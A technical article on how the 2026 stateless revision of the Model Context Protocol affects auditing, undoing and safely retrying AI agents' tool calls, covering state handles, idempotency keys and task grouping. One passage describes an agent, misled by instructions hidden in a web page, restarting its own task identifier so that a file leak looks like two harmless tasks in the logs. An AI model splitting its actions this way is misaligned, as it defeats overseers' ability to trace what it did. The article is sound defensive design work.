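# Keeping AI agent actions reversible and auditable when tool protocols carry no session state

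## What do a tool call, a session and an undo mean here?

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop to carry out a task. On each pass, the model either answers or chooses a tool, and the program returns the tool's result to the model. A tool is a function that another program performs, such as looking up a record, moving a file or charging a card. Many tools run on other companies' computers, so agents and tools need a common message format. The main one is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard released in late 2024. By July 2026, developers were downloading its main software kits nearly half a billion times a month, according to the Model Context Protocol project (2026). The directory for Anthropic's Claude products listed over 950 MCP servers at that time, according to the company's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

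A tool call that only reads leaves nothing to undo. A call that books, pays, deletes or sends has a side effect, meaning a change outside the agent. That change may be a mistake, a duplicate, or part of a task that later failed. Designers of distributed databases, which spread one task over several machines, have long dealt with these problems. They label each intended action with an idempotency key, so that a server can recognise a repeat, and they split a long task into a saga, a series of steps, each with an action that offsets it. How far these methods can make an agent's actions undoable and traceable depends partly on what the protocol between agent and tool keeps track of. MCP has kept track of less since 28 July 2026, when its maintainers removed the session, the protocol's own link between one request and the next.

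### One tool call, from the model to the server and back

An agent arranging a trip might book a flight for $400 and a hotel for $300, try to book a car and fail, and email the traveller. In this example, a different company runs the server behind each of the four tools.

In its architecture guide, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project names three participants. The host is the application that runs the agent, for example Claude Desktop or the code editor Visual Studio Code. For every server the host creates one client, a component that exchanges messages with that server and no other. The server, here the tool server, is the program that receives a call, carries it out and returns a result. The flight booking then goes as follows:

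1. The client asks the airline's server for its tools with a `tools/list` request. Each entry in the reply has a name, a description and a schema of the inputs the tool accepts. The host merges the lists from all its servers and gives them to the model.
2. The model picks `book_flight` and writes out the arguments, such as the flight number and the price. At this point nothing has happened outside the host.
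3. The host intercepts the choice. It may show the call to the user and wait for approval, and the maintainers recommend that a person always be able to refuse.
4. The client sends the server a `tools/call` request.
5. The server checks the arguments, reserves the seat and charges the card. The side effect happens here.
6. The server returns a result, the host adds it to the conversation, and the model reads it before choosing the next step.

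The car booking fails at step 5. *Tools* (2026), the section of the Model Context Protocol specification on tool calls, defines two ways to report errors. An unknown tool or a malformed message produces a protocol error. A failure inside the tool, such as a date in the past or a company with no cars left, returns an ordinary result with `isError` set to true and text explaining the problem. Clients should pass these results to the model so that it can adjust and try again. So by default, the model that made the earlier bookings also decides what to do about the incomplete trip.

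None of the four servers has information about the whole task. The Model Context Protocol maintainers made this a design principle. The full conversation stays with the host, and a server should not be able to "see into" other servers. The hotel's server receives a request for a room, which doesn't mention the flight, the car or the email unless the host or the model adds them to the arguments.

### The same call before and after July 2026

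Under the previous specification, which bears the date 2025-11-25, a client could not begin with the booking. The Model Context Protocol's *Lifecycle* (2025) required a handshake of three messages. First the client sent an `initialize` request, which gave its name, the protocol version it wanted to use and the optional features it supported (its capabilities). The server replied with its own version and capabilities, and could add a session identifier in a header of the reply. The client confirmed with a short `notifications/initialized` message. Only then came the booking, with the identifier attached:

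```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Content-Type: application/json
Accept: application/json, text/event-stream
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2025-11-25
MCP-Session-Id: 7c20e4d1-58ab

{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 2, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {
   "name": "book_flight",
   "arguments": {"flight": "XY123", "price_usd": 400}}}
```

Under the specification of 2026-07-28 the client sends the booking straight away, as one request. The layout here follows the Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026), the rules for sending MCP messages over the web:

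```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Content-Type: application/json
Accept: application/json, text/event-stream
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: book_flight

{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 1, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {
   "name": "book_flight",
   "arguments": {"flight": "XY123", "price_usd": 400},
   "_meta": {
     "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
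     "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {},
     "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo":
       {"name": "travel-app", "version": "1.0"}}}}
```

Every request now carries, in its `_meta` field, the information that the handshake used to settle once. The Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) requires the protocol version and the client's capabilities but only recommends including the client's name. The protocol does not verify that name, so servers should not base security decisions on it. The `id` only pairs a reply with its request. It must differ from the `id`s of the client's other unanswered requests, but the client may reuse it later, so it can't permanently identify the booking.

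The maintainers made the change so that any instance of a server can answer any request. A busy service runs many instances, which are identical copies of its server, behind a load balancer that spreads requests among them. If one instance keeps a client's session in its memory, the load balancer has to keep sending that client to the same instance, or all the instances have to share a store of sessions. Google, whose engineers helped lead the redesign, reports that this requirement became "a hard wall" when it deployed MCP servers on its cloud. With self-contained requests, the load balancer can send requests to each instance in turn. The headers also let a gateway route, limit or log calls by method and tool name without opening the message body.

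The old session offered limited help with tracking or undoing an agent's actions. The handshake was compulsory, but server developers could choose whether to assign a session identifier, as Vaswani (2026) notes in *Migrate Sessions to Stateless Requests with MCP 2026-07-28*. The Model Context Protocol's *Transports* (2025) defines a session as related interactions between one client and one server. The server could end the session at any time and would then answer 404 ("not found") to further requests under that identifier. The trip above would have involved up to four sessions, with no identifier common to all of them. A session also could not be rolled back like a transaction, so closing it would have ended the link without cancelling the flight.

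Both versions are in use. Clients built with the official TypeScript kit perform the 2025 handshake unless their developers opt in to the new revision, according to the Model Context Protocol's guide to the kit, *Supporting protocol revision 2026-07-28*. The next revision is due on 30 March 2027, according to the maintainers' roadmap, updated in November (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

### What a server still keeps

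"Stateless" describes only the protocol, and the server can still store data after it replies. The Model Context Protocol maintainers described this as "Stateless protocol, stateful applications" when they presented the release candidate. The airline's server still stores the reservation, the passenger's name and the payment. To cancel the flight a month later, the agent or a person gives the booking reference.

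The new rules forbid a server from using earlier requests, even ones on the same connection, to infer who is calling or for what purpose. Anything that has to last from one call to the next needs an explicit identifier, which the client passes each time. *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026), the proposal that ended sessions, says that the server owns the state and the client holds a name for it.

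### Repeatable, reversible, compensable, auditable

MCP has no message for undoing a finished call. A client can cancel a running request by closing the response stream, and the server should then stop work as soon as practical, but this doesn't reverse a card charge that has already gone through. To reverse a booking, the agent has to call another tool, if the server's developer has written one. In Google's example of a long-running job, `process_refund` is a separate tool that takes an order number and an amount. Whether such a call counts as an undo depends on the meaning of the word, which tends to cover four different properties.

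An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing beyond what the first execution changed, but it may still be irreversible. Nuxt's *Annotations & input examples*, documentation for a web-development framework, labels a `delete-user` tool both "destructive" and "idempotent". Deleting the same account a second time has no further effect, but without a backup the first deletion can't be undone.

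An action is reversible if further available actions can restore an acceptably equivalent state. Adding a pair of shoes to an online basket is reversible because removing them leaves the basket as it was. But it is not idempotent, so an agent that sends the request twice may end up with two pairs. Whether a restored state is acceptable depends on who is affected. A full refund that arrives after ten days may be good enough for a company but not for a traveller who needed the money that week.

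Compensation is weaker than reversal because it offsets an earlier action without erasing it. For example, an email giving a traveller the wrong departure time is compensable but not reversible. The agent can send a correction, which is usually enough, but the first message stays in the inbox and the traveller may already have acted on it. Payments often fall between the two. A refund offsets a charge, but both entries remain on the statement and any cancellation fee is lost.

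An action is auditable if someone can establish from records afterwards what happened, on whose authority and with what result. A permanent deletion with a complete log entry is auditable but still irreversible. If an agent changes a setting on a server that keeps no log and changes it back an hour later, the change was reversible but not auditable, because nobody looking at the server can tell that the setting was different for that hour.

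MCP gives developers a way to describe only part of this. In a blog post of March 2026, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project reviewed the four behavioural hints that a server can attach to a tool:

| Hint | What it tells the client | Value if the developer leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | the tool changes nothing | false |
| `destructiveHint` | its changes destroy something and do not merely add | true |
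| `idempotentHint` | a repeat with the same arguments is safe | false |
| `openWorldHint` | the tool deals with outside parties or systems | true |

Only the third hint matches one of the four properties. There is no hint for reversible, compensable or auditable, and "destructive" is a poor substitute for "irreversible". Moving a file to the trash is arguably destructive, but the user can restore the file. Sending an email only adds a message, so a developer could fairly mark it as non-destructive, even though nobody can unsend it. A separate Model Context Protocol (2026) post from the same month, on a development site, describes a possible `reversibleHint` that would make this distinction. In November 2026, the Model Context Protocol group that studies annotations still listed only the original four as current. The server's developer writes the hints, and clients must treat them as untrusted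 unless they trust the server.

Applied to the trip, the distinctions come out differently at each step:

| Step | Outcome | Effect of carrying out the call twice | What could offset it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight | $400 charged | a second ticket and another $400, unless the server recognises the repeat | cancellation and refund, less any fee |
| Hotel | $300 charged | a second room and another $300, unless the server recognises the repeat | cancellation, if the hotel's terms still allow it |
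| Car | error, no booking | a second attempt, which might succeed | nothing to offset, if the error was accurate |
| Email | message delivered | a second copy | a correction, which does not remove the first message |

The traveller has now spent $700 and has no car. If the trip won't work without one, cleaning up takes at least three new calls, each to a different server, to cancel the flight, cancel the hotel and send a second email. Any of these calls can fail, as the car booking did.

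## What can overseers no longer see when servers keep no session?

People who oversee agents need to tell which calls belong together. To cancel the flight and the hotel, someone first has to work out that both bookings were for the same trip. A security team investigating a leak has the same problem, as does a company that wants to stop one misbehaving agent without stopping the others. Until July 2026, the operator of a server that issued session identifiers could sort its log by them. This is no longer possible, and several other things that depended on the session are also gone.

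### What the session carried

In the proposal to remove sessions, Alexander lists the features whose lifetime was tied to a session and the uses that operators had found for the identifier. Six of these matter for oversight:

| What the session carried | What replaces it | Who holds it now | What an overseer loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application state, such as a basket | a state handle, passed as an argument | the server stores the contents, the model carries the handle | a link between calls that did not depend on the model |
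| Tool lists that changed during a session | a list that depends on the server and the caller's permissions | the server | a way to hide a tool until the agent has completed an earlier step |
| Subscriptions to changes | a stream of notifications that the client opens | the client, which must reopen it after a break | changes that happen during the break |
| A key for joining log entries | the caller's account, or an identifier that the host adds | the login system or the host | a server-side view of one run of an agent |
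| A key for rate limits | the caller's account, or the tool's name | the server or a gateway | a way to slow one run without slowing the user's other agents |
| A signal that work had ended | an expiry time or a deletion tool | the server's developer and the model | a moment at which to clean up or check for unfinished work |

Developers could exert mild control over an agent by changing its tool list. A database server could offer only `connect_database` at first and add `query` and `list_tables` once the agent had connected. The Model Context Protocol specification now forbids changing the list as a side effect of earlier requests, though the list may vary with the permissions in the caller's credentials. The database server therefore lists all three tools from the start, and `query` requires a `connection_id` that only `connect_database` returns. Hiding tools may have prevented some mistakes,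 since a model is less likely to try a tool it has never seen. But servers can still check each call when it arrives, which is a stronger protection. The change also helps reviewers, who can examine one stable list for each level of permission.

Subscriptions lost more, because the maintainers removed the previous revision's mechanism for redelivering missed messages, according to the Model Context Protocol changelog. Under Model Context Protocol's *Subscriptions* (2026), a client sends a `subscriptions/listen` request that names the changes it should be notified of, such as changes to a file called `config.json`. The server confirms which of these it will report and labels every notification with the number of that request. If the connection breaks, the client has to subscribe again. The official Python kit neither replays missed events nor reopens the stream by itself, according to Model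 Context Protocol's *subscriptions*, the kit's reference page for the feature, so the client is supposed to fetch the current state instead. If an agent changes `config.json` during the break and then changes it back, a monitoring program that fetches the file afterwards finds nothing unusual.

Alexander advises operators to count calls for rate limits by authenticated principal, meaning the account or key behind a request. Gateways can also count by tool. Neither count separates one agent from another. If a user is allowed 100 calls an hour and runs five agents, one agent stuck in a loop can use up the calls the other four need. A per-session limit would prevent this if the host opened a separate session for each agent.

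Servers could also use the end of a session as a signal to delete stored state. The older server that Vaswani migrated had a callback that deleted a client's stored connection when it closed, and the migrated version has none. Kearns (2026), in *MCP in production*, warns server teams that there is now "no session timeout to lean on". The team has to give each piece of stored state an owner, a lifetime and a way to delete it. Overseers lose the signal too, so the server's log looks the same whether an agent has abandoned a task halfway or is about to make its next call.

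### How a state handle works

Alexander's example is a shop that used to keep one basket per session. With a state handle, a purchase takes these steps:

1. The model calls `create_basket`. The server creates an empty basket, records which account owns it and returns the identifier `bsk_a1b2c3`.
2. The host adds the result to the conversation, where the model can read the identifier.
3. The model calls `add_item` with the identifier and the product code for a pair of shoes.
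4. Whichever instance of the server receives the call looks up the basket in shared storage, checks that the caller may use it and adds the shoes.
5. The model calls `checkout` with the same identifier.
6. If the model never checks out, the server deletes the basket after a set time, such as 24 hours without activity. A later call then returns an error explaining that the basket has expired, so that the model can create a new one.

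MCP has no special field or message for handles. A handle such as `bsk_a1b2c3` appears as ordinary text, first in a tool's result and then in an argument to a later call. A monitoring program therefore has to infer from tool names and descriptions which text refers to live state. Alexander suggests that a later proposal could label handles.

The check in step 4 matters because handles spread through chat logs, instructions between agents, and copied text. Having a handle therefore doesn't authorise someone to use it. Alexander compares handles to the address of a Google document, which many people may see although only some can open the document. A server with user accounts should check the handle against the caller's account on every call. If it doesn't, anyone who obtains a basket's identifier can check out the basket. Nwodo and Garg (2026) call this failure "handle forgery" in *Governance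 as Infrastructure*. They want the audit record to include the handle, its owner and the outcome of the check. Without the outcome, an overseer reading the record can't tell a legitimate call from a forged one.

Servers without accounts cannot check whether a handle belongs to the caller, so anyone who holds it gets access. Alexander recommends that these servers let handles expire and generate them with at least 128 bits of secure randomness, which makes them impractical to guess.

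Handles can make a single call much easier to review. Madabhushi (2026), in *MCP sessions are gone. Where should your state live?*, compares two versions of a checkout tool. The session-based version takes no arguments, so a person asked to approve `checkout()` cannot see which basket the agent will buy, and someone reading the log later has to work it out from earlier calls. The newer version takes the basket's identifier, so the approval prompt and the log can both show it.

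The same applies to settings. On some servers, an agent first calls `select_environment` and then `tail_logs(100)`, which reads the last 100 log lines from the selected environment. If two calls select different environments at about the same time, the result depends on which selection came last. Madabhushi would pass the environment in the log call and have the server include the environment's name, such as "Production", in its reply. When a tool deletes data, a reviewer would want to know whether the target is the live system or a test copy.

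Explicit handles don't stop an agent from choosing the wrong basket. If a user has three open baskets, and each handle is a string of random characters, the model has little basis for choosing between them. Madabhushi suggests a `list_carts` tool that returns a readable name and an item count for each basket, such as "Birthday gifts" with three items. The server can repeat the name in every reply, so that a mistake shows up before checkout.

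### When a summary drops the handle

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a conversation grows too long, many hosts replace the older part with a summary, a step called compaction. If the summary omits a handle, the model can no longer refer to the state that handle identifies.

Suppose an agent asks a cloud provider's server for a test machine that costs $2 an hour and receives the handle `vm_7d20`. Forty calls later, the host compresses the early conversation to "created a test machine and ran the first tests". The agent no longer has the handle, so it can't use the machine or shut it down. It creates a second machine, finishes the tests and deletes that one. The first keeps running at $48 a day. The provider's log shows that the first machine is idle but not why, since a machine whose agent is waiting for a person's approval would look the same.

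Alexander holds the client mainly responsible for making sure that handles survive compaction. Server developers can help by providing a `destroy_*` tool for releasing state, a `list_*` tool for finding it again and an expiry time in the tool's description, where the model can read it. MCP requires none of these. An expiry time short enough to keep the bill low may delete a machine that a user meant to return to after the weekend.

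Alexander answers this objection by arguing that compaction damages any long task. If a summary leaves out recent results, the model no longer has a record of what it put in the basket, even with a session. But in a session the client attached the identifier automatically, so the model could still call `checkout()` and reach the same basket, provided the client had kept the session open long enough.

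### Why a server cannot group calls on its own

Without a session, a server usually has only the arguments and the caller's credentials by which to group requests. Suppose a company's file server receives the following calls from one account within an hour:

- search for files containing "salary"
- read three spreadsheets
- create a folder
- copy the spreadsheets into the folder
- create a public link to the folder

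Each call is ordinary by itself. If one agent made all of them in a single task, the company may have a leak. If they came from three agents doing unrelated tasks for the same person, the last agent may have shared the wrong folder by mistake, or the user may have asked it to share that folder. The company would respond differently in each case, but the calls look the same.

Grouping by account would at least bring these five calls together. It works less well when a company gives all its agents one shared account, because the log mixes the work of hundreds of people. Nwodo and Garg call this shared credential the "most corrosive" of the bad practices they list. The operator also has to collect logs from every instance of the server, since the load balancer may have sent each call to a different machine. And if the agent reads the spreadsheets on one company's server and emails them through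 another's, neither operator sees the whole sequence. Sessions didn't solve that problem either, because each covered only one server.

Undoing an agent's run raises the same difficulty. Under the old revision, a file server could store the session identifier with every change and later reverse all the changes with that identifier. Now the operator might select changes by account and time, but that could also reverse edits the user made by hand in the same hour. Selecting by handle covers only one basket or folder, and a task may involve several. The host has the full conversation, so it can list the calls to undo, as long as it has kept them.

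A developer could rebuild something like a session by having the server offer a `start_task` tool and require the resulting identifier on every call. Alexander points out that a single identifier that the model creates at the start of a conversation can express anything a session could. This is good enough for keeping track of a basket, but it has a security weakness because the agent under supervision now supplies the label that others use to supervise it. Client software attached the old session identifier, whereas the model writes the arguments of a tool call. An agent that follows malicious instructions hidden in a web page could call `start_task` again halfway through, and the leak would appear in the log as two harmless tasks.

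A host can avoid this by attaching an identifier itself. Since January 2026, ChatGPT has added an anonymised conversation identifier, `openai/session`, to its tool calls, according to OpenAI's *Plugin UI changelog*. App developers also need such an identifier for ordinary reasons. In the OpenAI forum thread *Is a conversation-level identifier available to MCP servers in ChatGPT Apps SDK?*, the developer of a diagram editor asked how to tell which calls came from the same conversation, because each edit built on the last.

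This identifier belongs to one company's product, and server operators can't count on receiving it. In another thread, *_meta field now missing from tools/call POST request from openai*, developers reported that their requests no longer included the field that holds such data, although the documentation still described it. MCP also defines common field names for trace identifiers, which hosts and servers can use to match their records.

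### How much did sessions ever provide?

The maintainers reply that sessions never had a consistent meaning. The specification did not define when a session should begin or end, so each host decided. Alexander found that ChatGPT opened a new session for every tool call, and that Claude.ai had done so until recently. Most desktop programs and code editors opened one session at launch and kept it until the program closed. Web applications typically opened one per page load. Almost no client resumed a session after losing the connection, and there was no convention for whether an agent working for another agent should share the other agent's session.

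This weakens the case for using sessions for oversight. If the file-server calls had come from ChatGPT under that arrangement, the log would have shown each call in its own session, and a per-session rate limit would never have triggered. If they had come from a code editor, they might have shared one session with a week of unrelated conversations, and undoing "everything from this session" would have destroyed a week of good work.

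Sessions could also mix up conversations if a developer misjudged what a session covered. Two conversations could then share state on one server, and instructions from one could influence the other. Shaun Smith, an MCP maintainer at the AI platform Hugging Face, has called sessions "almost a side effect of the transport", according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *Stateless*, a report on a conference talk.

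To estimate how many projects would suffer, Alexander reports an automated survey of 1,000 randomly chosen open-source MCP servers, in which a language model classified each project's code:

| Use of the session identifier | Share of servers |
|---|---|
| No reference to it in the application | 90.0% |
| Standard code that matches requests to connections | 3.5% |
| Set up but never read | 2.8% |
| Application state stored under it | 2.5% |
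| Routing in a proxy or gateway | 0.7% |
| Login data tied to it | 0.5% |

Only 25 of the 1,000 surveyed projects kept application state under a session identifier. The survey is good evidence that removing sessions would break few open-source servers, but weaker evidence about how it would affect oversight. It has no separate category for servers that wrote the identifier into their logs, although Alexander mentions elsewhere that some did. It also counts projects rather than calls, so a hobby project has the same weight as a server with millions of users, and it leaves out companies' private servers and monitoring systems.

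Alexander also answers the objection that servers would lose their signal to clean up, replying that sessions rarely ended at a useful moment. Depending on the client, they ended after each call, when a page reloaded, or only when the program closed, so servers already relied on expiry times. Alexander responds to a second objection, that models might garble or forget long identifiers, by noting that current models reliably carry file paths, web addresses and similar strings through a conversation, but treats compaction as the harder case.

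A third objection is that strangers might gain access by using handles found in a chat log. Alexander replies that session identifiers carried a similar risk that was less visible. The session manager in the official Python kit did not check that a request came from the user who had opened the session, so another logged-in user who obtained the identifier could take over the session.

The proposal also gives two reasons for not making sessions optional. As long as any server might change its tool list during a session, a client has to fetch the list again for every new session. A host running 20 agents against 10 servers would make 200 such requests instead of 10. A session also forces everything into the same scope. If several agents research products for one order, they should share a basket, but each needs its own browser. Sessions can't provide both, but separate handles for the basket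 and each browser can.

The last argument is that people can see the handles. Handles appear in tool results and so become part of the transcript, whereas the session identifier travelled in a header that neither the user nor the model normally saw. A user who reopens a saved conversation on another device gets the handles back with it, and a reviewer can follow `bsk_a1b2c3` from creation to checkout.

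The maintainers' case is convincing on cleanup and access control. Operators who relied on sessions for either already had weak protection, and every request carried credentials even before July. The change is probably an improvement for application state, because each call now specifies the object it affects.

The loss of the grouping key is harder to dismiss. A company that ran both the host and the servers could open one session per task and reliably group its logs by task, regardless of how other hosts used sessions. Public servers without accounts also lost a way to tell clients apart. Hugging Face first ran its server without sessions, which worked well except that staff could not track which clients were making which calls, so they began issuing session identifiers. Even an identifier that lasted for only one launch of a program could distinguish one user's copy from another's, and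 without accounts there is no obvious substitute.

Operators may lose the key sooner than they expect. Vaswani notes that a server built with the new TypeScript kit, in its standard compatibility mode, handles requests without sessions even when they come from older clients. To keep the old behaviour, the operator must run the old request handler alongside the new one. The Agentic AI Foundation's report described a plan to move sessions into an optional extension for deployments that needed them. In late November 2026, however, the Model Context Protocol project's index of proposals included extensions for tasks, events and skills, but none for sessions.

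### How Agent2Agent links related work

Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that agents use to delegate work to one another, does have a field for grouping. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* gives each piece of work, called a task, its own identifier, and provides an optional context identifier that groups related tasks and messages. Version 1.0 added an operation called `ListTasks` that lets a client request, for instance, all tasks in context `ctx-19` that are still running. Before that, according to Ghumare (2026) in *A2A v1.0*, a client that lost its task identifiers lost the work too.

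This addresses much the same problem as the forgotten test machine. MCP's maintainers instead removed the request for listing long-running jobs, because they saw no safe way to limit the list without sessions (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A2A limits the list to tasks that the caller has permission to see. As with MCP's handles, knowing a task's identifier should not be enough to access the task.

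An A2A context may not cover a whole chain of agents. In the agent networks of the software company MuleSoft, each broker, an agent that passes work on to others, creates its own context and task identifiers for the requests it receives. If a travel broker hands a trip to a booking broker, the two record the same trip under different contexts, and an overseer has to match the records to trace the trip from start to finish.

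## How can a tool call be repeated without acting twice?

Suppose the airline's server charges $400 for the flight, and the connection fails before the reply reaches the host. The host can't determine whether the traveller has a ticket. Sending the call again may buy a second ticket, but doing nothing may leave the traveller without a seat. An idempotency key would let the server identify the second call as a repeat, but MCP has no standard field for one, and its July 2026 revision removed a way of recovering lost replies.

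### What a missing reply leaves unknown

When a host hears nothing within its time limit, any of four things may have happened:

| What happened | Card charged? | Result of sending the call again |
|---|---|---|
| The request never reached the server | no | one booking |
| The server failed before it charged the card | no | one booking |
| The server charged the card and the reply got lost | yes | two bookings |
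| The server is still working | not yet | possibly two bookings |

The host cannot tell these cases apart. Munjal's conference talk *Why MCP actions aren’t as safe as you think* calls a timeout "an unknown — not a no".

Engineers describe how a system copes with this by how often an action can take effect:

- **At most once:** the sender sends the request once and never repeats it. The action happens once or not at all.
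- **At least once:** the sender repeats the request until a reply arrives. The action happens one or more times.
- **Effectively once:** the sender repeats the request until a reply arrives, and the receiver answers repeats with the first result. Several requests may arrive, but the action happens once.

At-least-once execution is fine for looking up a weather forecast, but it can cause a bill to be paid twice. Suppose a company's agents make 10,000 payments a day, and 0.2% of the replies get lost after the payment has gone through. If the host retries those 20 payments and the server can't recognise repeats, the company pays about 20 bills twice. At $400 each, the duplicates come to about $8,000 a day.

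| Policy | Double payments a day | Payments with an unknown outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Never retry | 0 | 20, plus any whose request got lost |
| Retry without keys | about 20 | almost none |
| Retry with keys | 0 | almost none |

Retries can also multiply. Munjal warns that five layers of software may each retry on their own. Even with three layers, such as the agent, the host and a network library, three tries at each layer could turn one call into 27 attempts. Munjal recommends choosing one layer to handle retries and having the others pass failures up to it.

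### What the July 2026 rules do to a broken call

A Model Context Protocol (MCP) server can answer a call with a single message or with a stream, which stays open for progress reports until the final result. The MCP transport rules now state that closing the stream "MUST be treated by the server as cancellation of that request". Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026) extends this to any disconnection by the client. It also recommends that clients set a time limit for every request and close the stream when it expires. A server therefore can't distinguish a user pressing "stop" from a lost Wi-Fi connection.

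Under the previous revision, clients cancelled requests with a separate message, and servers could let them reconnect to a broken stream and collect what they had missed. According to SEP-2575, the proposal that made the Model Context Protocol stateless, the maintainers removed reconnection because it would require a server to keep data about each request after its connection failed. The proposal directs developers who need durable results to tasks, a separate feature for long-running jobs.

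The transport rules don't tell the client what to do after a broken stream. The Model Context Protocol changelog does. It says that the break "loses the in-flight request" and that clients must issue it again as a new request with a new identifier. Taken literally, this would oblige a client to repeat every interrupted payment. A more plausible reading is that a client that still wants a result has to send a new request, because it can't resume the old one. Either way, the flight booking could go as follows:

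1. The client sends `book_flight` as request 41.
2. One instance of the airline's server reserves a seat and charges $400.
3. The connection drops before the reply arrives. The server treats this as a cancellation, but the work is already done. It may not send any further messages about request 41.
4. The client sends the same arguments as request 42, and the load balancer passes them to another instance.
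5. That instance receives a valid request with a new number, reserves another seat and charges another $400.

Cancelling a call before repeating it doesn't prevent a duplicate action, because the server may ignore the cancellation if the work is complete or can't be stopped. The client receives no confirmation and should ignore any reply that arrives after it cancels.

A cancellation can also stop a call partway through. The Model Context Protocol documentation for the official Ruby SDK shows a tool that works through a list and checks before each item whether the client has cancelled. If so, the tool stops and the server sends no result. If such a tool were sending 500 invoices, it might stop after 200, and the client wouldn't know which customers had received one. Retrying from the beginning would bill those 200 customers twice.

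A server can't reliably detect repeats by comparing arguments, because two identical calls may both be intentional. A parent might buy two $20 gift cards from the same shop within a minute, one for each child. If the server discards the second call as a duplicate, one child gets no card. Only the caller can indicate whether the second call is a retry or a new purchase.

### How an idempotency key works

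The caller gives each intended action its own key. The host's software should create the key before the first attempt, save it, and send it with every retry. For example, it creates two keys to buy two gift cards, but sends the same key again if it is buying one card and the reply gets lost.

Take a tool called `add_credit`, which adds money to a customer's balance at a shop. The host's side looks like this:

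```text
key = random_id()
save("add $50 credit", arguments, key)      # before the first attempt

repeat up to 5 times:
    reply = call("add_credit", arguments, key)
    if reply is a final result or error:
        save(reply)
        return reply
    wait, longer each time                  # no reply, or "in progress"

return "outcome unknown"                    # not "failed"
```

The server keeps a table of keys, with at most one row for each combination of caller and key:

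```text
function add_credit(caller, arguments, key):
    fingerprint = hash("add_credit", arguments)

    if insert_row(caller, key, fingerprint, "running") succeeds:
        begin transaction
            increase the balance by arguments.amount
            result = "credit added"
            update the row: status = "done", result = result
        commit
        return result

    row = read_row(caller, key)             # the key already exists
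    if row.fingerprint != fingerprint:
        return error "key belongs to a different call"
    if row.status == "running":
        return error "in progress, try again later"
    return row.result
```

A transaction is a group of database changes that take effect together or not at all. Here it includes both the balance increase and the update that marks the call as done. If the server made these changes separately, it could crash after adding the $50 but before recording that it had, and the retry would add another $50. With the transaction, a crash partway through leaves the balance unchanged and the row marked "running". The server needs a time limit after which a retry may take over such a row. It also has to stop the first attempt from committing after the takeover, since that attempt may only have been slow.

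A duplicate call may arrive while the first is still running. The database accepts only one row per key, so the duplicate can't start the work again, and the host receives an "in progress" error. A simpler program that checked for the key and then did the work would be unsafe, because it could check for both calls before saving anything for either. The Internet Engineering Task Force's draft *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* recommends the status code 409 ("conflict") for a retry that arrives during the original call.

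The fingerprint catches a key that the host reuses with different arguments. Suppose a bug attaches the key for a $50 credit to a request for $500. Without the check, the server would return "credit added" for a $500 credit it never made. The draft recommends code 422 for this error. The row also includes the caller's account, so one customer can't read another's result by presenting the same key.

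The server should store only final outcomes. If the database was too busy to start the work, the server should release the key so that a retry can run. It should also release the key when its reply only asks the user for more input, as in MCP's multi round-trip requests. A refusal such as "no cars left" is harder to classify. If the server stores it, every retry with that key gets the same answer even after another customer returns a car, so the agent needs a new key to try again.

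Servers can't keep keys forever. If the shop deletes them after 24 hours and the host retries after 30, the server will treat the retry as a new call and add the credit again. The server's developer should publish how long keys last, and the host should stop retrying before they expire. This takes some care with agents, because a task may wait over a weekend for a person's approval. A server could also put an expiry date in the key format and refuse expired keys.

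*Implementing Linearizability at Large Scale and Low Latency* (Lee et al., 2015) describes RIFL, a general mechanism for making a repeated remote call take effect only once, and its use in the storage system RAMCloud. Servers keep a record of each finished call and can delete it once the client confirms that it received the reply, so RIFL needs no fixed limit on keeping records while a client remains active. If the client disappears, the servers delete its remaining records after a lease expires. RIFL stores each record with the data that the call changed, so that both move together when the data moves to another machine. An MCP service with many instances similarly needs a shared table of keys, since a retry can reach any instance.

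The method becomes more complicated when the effect happens outside the server's database. An airline can't include a card company's charge in its own transaction, but it can save an instruction to charge the card in the same transaction as the reservation. A separate program then carries out the instruction. This is called an outbox. The separate program can lose a reply too, so it has to send its own key to the card company. Duplicates are still possible if the last system involved accepts no keys. For example, an email system without them may send the traveller two confirmations.

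A key also can't prevent a duplicate if the agent creates a new key for an action it already requested, which can happen when the agent restarts or rewords its request.

### What to do when a tool takes no key

Some calls are safe to repeat because of how the developer designed them. Munjal compares `set_quantity(7)`, which leaves seven items in the basket even if it is sent twice, with `increment()`, which adds another item each time. But if the user reduces the quantity to three before a late retry of `set_quantity(7)` arrives, the retry raises it to seven again. The server can prevent this by numbering each version of the basket and accepting a change only if the agent gives the current version number.

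For other calls, Munjal advises agents to check the current state before acting again. If the reply from `book_flight` is lost, the agent could list the traveller's bookings and look for the flight. This works only if the server offers a tool for listing bookings and the agent can recognise its own booking. It can also fail if the agent checks while the first call is still running, because the flight may not be listed yet and a retry would book it twice. If the agent can neither repeat a call safely nor check its outcome, the host should ask a person before trying again.

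### Why `idempotentHint` is not a key

MCP's `idempotentHint` marks a whole tool as safe to repeat. It doesn't identify individual actions, as an idempotency key would. If `send_payment` carries the hint, a retry should be safe, but neither the hint nor the request identifies the retry as a repeat of the same payment.

If `send_payment` takes a key among its arguments and the server checks it, the hint is accurate, because a call with the same arguments includes the same key. But the host can't learn from the hint which argument is the key, how long the key lasts or when to create a new one.

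The hint may also be wrong, since nothing in MCP checks it against what the tool does. Munjal's main example is a refund tool marked as idempotent that pays again on every call. Other examples involve effects that the developer may not have thought to count:

- A tool called `create_or_update_ticket` leaves one ticket however often an agent calls it, but each call also emails 14 people.
- A tool called `ensure_user` sounds harmless but replaces the user's access key on every call, so three retries lock out three connected programs.

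These examples come from a talk, so they show how retries can go wrong but not how often they do. They suggest that a host shouldn't automatically retry payments based only on the hint.

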